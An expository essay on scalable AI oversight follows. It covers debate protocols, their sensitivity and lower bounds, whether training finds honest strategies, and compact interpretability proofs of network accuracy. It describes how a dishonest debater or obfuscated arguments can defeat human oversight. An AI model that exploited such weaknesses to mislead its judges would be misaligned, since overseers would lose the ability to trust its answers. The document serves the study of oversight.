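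*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by making Alice write out her whole argument. Bob points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. For an argument of T steps, an honest debater needs about T log T time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements does not grow with T. But the method only covers arguments that a person could check in full, given enough time.

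The main theorem also allows for judges whose answers vary. It uses a number K that measures how sensitive the conclusion is to the judge. If every probability of a "yes" from the judge shifts by at most 0.001, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than 0.001 × K. The number of judgements is proportional to K², so the method saves effort only when K is well below √T, where T is the number of steps in the argument. For a million steps, that means well below 1,000.

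A constant number of judgements can still be large. With K = 1, the published protocol samples the disputed step 192 × 150² × log 100 times, which takes about 20 million human judgements. The honest side then wins with a probability of at least 3/5, and raising that to 99% takes about 130 repetitions. As with Zhang's bound of 70 million, the main achievement was proving a finite bound, and a more careful proof could probably lower it a great deal. A smaller constant would be directly useful here because people have to supply the judgements.

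### Prover–estimator debate

The 2025 protocol again lets Alice break a claim into subclaims without writing everything out. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim and no longer has to find the false one. Alice then chooses a subclaim whose probability she says is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim, and human judgement settles the last one.

In the example with ten ranges, Bob can give each of Alice's claims a 90% chance of being true. Alice doesn't know where the divisor is either, so she will probably pick a true claim, and Bob's estimate will be off by only 0.1. If she repeats the trick one level down, his estimate will be off by about 0.01. Her reward is proportional to his error, so she gains very little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities in which Alice detects almost no errors on average, using not much more computation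 than she does.

An honest Alice can win only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims have a limited effect on the conclusion. The number ρ measures the largest such effect. Suppose a claim depends on what most studies found, and two thirds of them support it. Overturning the majority requires flipping a quarter of the supporting studies, which gives ρ = 4. If the conclusion instead requires all of 100 subclaims to be true, ρ is 100, because a single error overturns it.

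The guarantee applies when, for nearly all questions, Alice can answer all the subclaims and her arguments are stable. In equilibrium, she then answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, where ε is an error level chosen in advance. When only unstable arguments are available, the protocol rejects them, including the correct ones. The protocol therefore needs stable arguments to be useful, but not to protect Bob against false arguments.

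Bob's effort is polynomial in the length n of the question, but it can be very large. With three subclaims per step, five levels, ρ = 2 and a guarantee of more than 95% correct answers, the theorem's formula gives about 1.6 trillion × n operations, ignoring a constant factor.

The main theorem in an early preprint was wrong because it defined stability through conditional probabilities. Three researchers who later joined as authors found the error and repaired the proof. The July 2026 version includes the correction.

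### A limit for this kind of debate

In October 2026 the same three researchers and Jonah Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Bob can object if Alice's argument is too sensitive. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument, without needing to know which subclaims are false.

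Suppose Alice claims that 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion, when fewer than half do. At most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false, and a random choice among them finds a false one about a quarter of the time. With sensitivity ρ at each of d levels, one debate exposes a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d. For ρ = 4 and five levels this is 1 in 1,024, so about 4,700 debates, each ending in one human judgement, give a 99% chance of exposing a false answer. Checking every branch of a five-level argument with 99 subclaims per step would take about 9.5 billion judgements.

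Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of questions that Bob and the judge together put to human judgement, including those for which Bob predicts the answer. If they can learn about human judgement only by asking such questions, they need at least 0.98 × ρ^d of them to reach the right answer 99% of the time. In the example that is 1,004 questions, so the protocol is within a factor of five of the best possible. This is a barrier in the sense used for sieves, because better tuning can gain little and a large improvement needs another kind of information about human judgement or further assumptions about the problem.

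A protocol with only one AI system has a similar difficulty. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate needs two equally able systems, one of them truthful. They cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no efficient single-system protocol can cover every computation that uses human judgement. Chen, Kalai and Xi's own protocols cover, among other cases, computations whose result doesn't change when a small share of the judgements is wrong. If that share is 1%, the most efficient version needs on the order of 100 judgements.

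Another measure is the number of bits that the judge has to read, and even a tiny improvement in its lower bound would be a breakthrough. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a circuit with s components can compute the answer, the judge needs to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits, which is 33 bits for a circuit with a billion components. The judge must read at least log₂ n bits whenever the answer depends on all n bits of the question. Raising this lower bound to log₂ n + 6 for some explicit problem in NP would prove that the problem needs circuits with at least 8n components. The best such bound on circuit size is about 5n, and complexity theorists have found it extremely hard to improve. Slow progress on the lower bound for debate would therefore be poor evidence about debate itself.

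### Whether training finds the honest strategy

A theorem about the best strategy does not guarantee that training will find it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) models debaters who must learn how the judge decides from the verdicts on their own debates. The paper constructs cases in which opposed debaters never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

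Wrong verdicts cause more mistakes in this setting than in standard online learning. For any constant d above 1, there are problems on which the best deterministic learner makes d mistakes if every verdict is right, but on the order of d × k mistakes if k verdicts are wrong. With d = 10 and 100 wrong verdicts, that is about 1,000 mistakes, ignoring constant factors. In standard online learning, the number of mistakes would stay close to the number of wrong labels.

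*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) treats each training objective as a proxy for what people want, and studies how many proxies a system has to learn from before it does well on related ones. Any bound on that number depends on how the training proxies relate to the others. The same difficulty arises with a high PGR on a benchmark.

### Proving how accurate a network is

The debate theorems apply to idealised debaters, but in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) prove lower bounds on the accuracy of specific trained networks. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network used in chatbots, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest.

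There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can find a network's exact accuracy by running it on all of them. This is a valid proof, but a very long one. A shorter proof has to use some understanding of how the network works. These networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, and mostly copy whatever they attend to.

Because attention takes a weighted average, the proof can skip most inputs. For the input 17, 50, 23, 31, the proof checks only the simpler inputs that also end in 31, have 50 as their largest number and contain at most one other value, either 17 or 23. If the network answers 50 on all of these, it must also answer 50 on the original. Replacing parts of the network with simple approximations, and assuming the worst about what they leave out, gives even shorter proofs.

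| Proof | Accuracy proved (average) | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷, about 140 trillion |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 95.31% | 2²⁵, about 34 million |
| Approximate parts of the network | 70.2% | 2²¹, about 2 million |
| The same, with a cruder estimate of sums | 34.9% | 2²¹, about 2 million |

The last two rows describe the same networks and proofs of about the same length. The cruder estimate takes the worst case of each of two terms separately, even when the two worst cases would require the same input number to have two different values. Removing most of this slack doubles the proved accuracy. Like a bound on prime gaps, the proved accuracy depends on both the object and the quality of the argument about it.

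The best possible bound is the true accuracy, which Gross and colleagues know only because the networks are tiny. AXRP's *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025) presents such proofs as a way to test whether interpretability research explains how networks work inside. For that purpose, a result is better if it gives a tighter bound with a proof of the same length, or the same bound with a shorter proof.

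These theorems still concern averages, so a network with a proved accuracy of 95.31% could be wrong on up to 787,000 inputs. The general method works for any formally defined score, but nobody has formally defined safe behaviour for a chatbot.

### Larger networks

Small errors are the main obstacle to proofs about larger networks. One short proof in the 2024 paper approximates each of four matrices separately. The actual error in their product is small, but the proof has to assume that the four errors combine in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound is orders of magnitude too large, which makes the accuracy bound useless.

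Later work extended the method to other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) turns competing explanations of the same kind of network into proofs and compares the bounds they give. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains a type of layer that earlier analyses had left unexplained or described only by listing every input.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) moves to a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories. The proof uses a crosscoder, a tool that describes the activity in all layers with one shared set of features. At each layer, the proof multiplies the error so far by the most the layer could stretch it, then adds a new error. If every layer could triple an error, ten layers would multiply it by 59,049. The method gives a meaningful bound within a single layer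 but not for the whole model, even though the model is far smaller than any current chatbot.

The paper's most useful numbers are therefore measurements. One is a gap-closed score, on a scale from the loss with a layer's features removed to the loss of the original model. Keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the recovered performance in a specially trained crosscoder and 10% in an ordinary one.

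Another response is to give up worst-case guarantees. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center, estimates a network's average loss from its structure, without running it on sample inputs. For wide, untrained networks, this takes substantially less computation than sampling. Researchers at the center have conjectured that such estimates can match any other estimation procedure, but the estimates have no guaranteed minimum accuracy.

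### Does partial success count?

Alignment researchers disagree about how much this partial progress is worth. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that alignment must work on the first critical try, when a system is capable enough that people could not recover from a failure. If so, a method that closes 90% of a gap may be worth little, because the remaining 10% could include a fatal failure.

This objection applies to the 2025 debate theorem. A guarantee of more than 95% correct answers allows errors on almost one question in twenty, and those could be the questions that matter most. The October 2026 protocol is stronger in this respect, because honesty is the best strategy on every question. But it still depends on training finding that strategy and on the final human judgement being correct.

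Christiano's research method is to look for algorithms with no plausible story of how they would fail. Each counterexample counts as progress because it shows what a better algorithm has to handle. The history of debate fits this description. Christiano helped write the 2018 proposal, then worked with Barnes on obfuscated arguments, which defeat it when debaters have limited computing power. Others then designed prover–estimator debate to withstand them. The Heisenberg group example played a similar role in the Kakeya problem. A percentage would not have recorded what researchers learned from either counterexample.

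Christiano has also replied to Yudkowsky that people can still learn from experiments and failures before the one critical try. Jan Leike, who co-wrote the paper that introduced PGR, goes further in defending measurable, incremental gains. The state of compact proofs supports him on one point, since developers who waited for a useful bound on a whole language model would have nothing to guide their current training.

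The main question is whether weaker systems fail in the same ways as the systems that will matter most. If they do, measured gains on today's models are evidence about later ones, and researchers can correct many mistakes in time. If new kinds of failure appear only at the critical point, a rising score could be misleading until they appear. A theorem about debate does not assume this resemblance, but it does assume stable arguments, reliable judges and successful training, and researchers would have to check those conditions on the later systems themselves.
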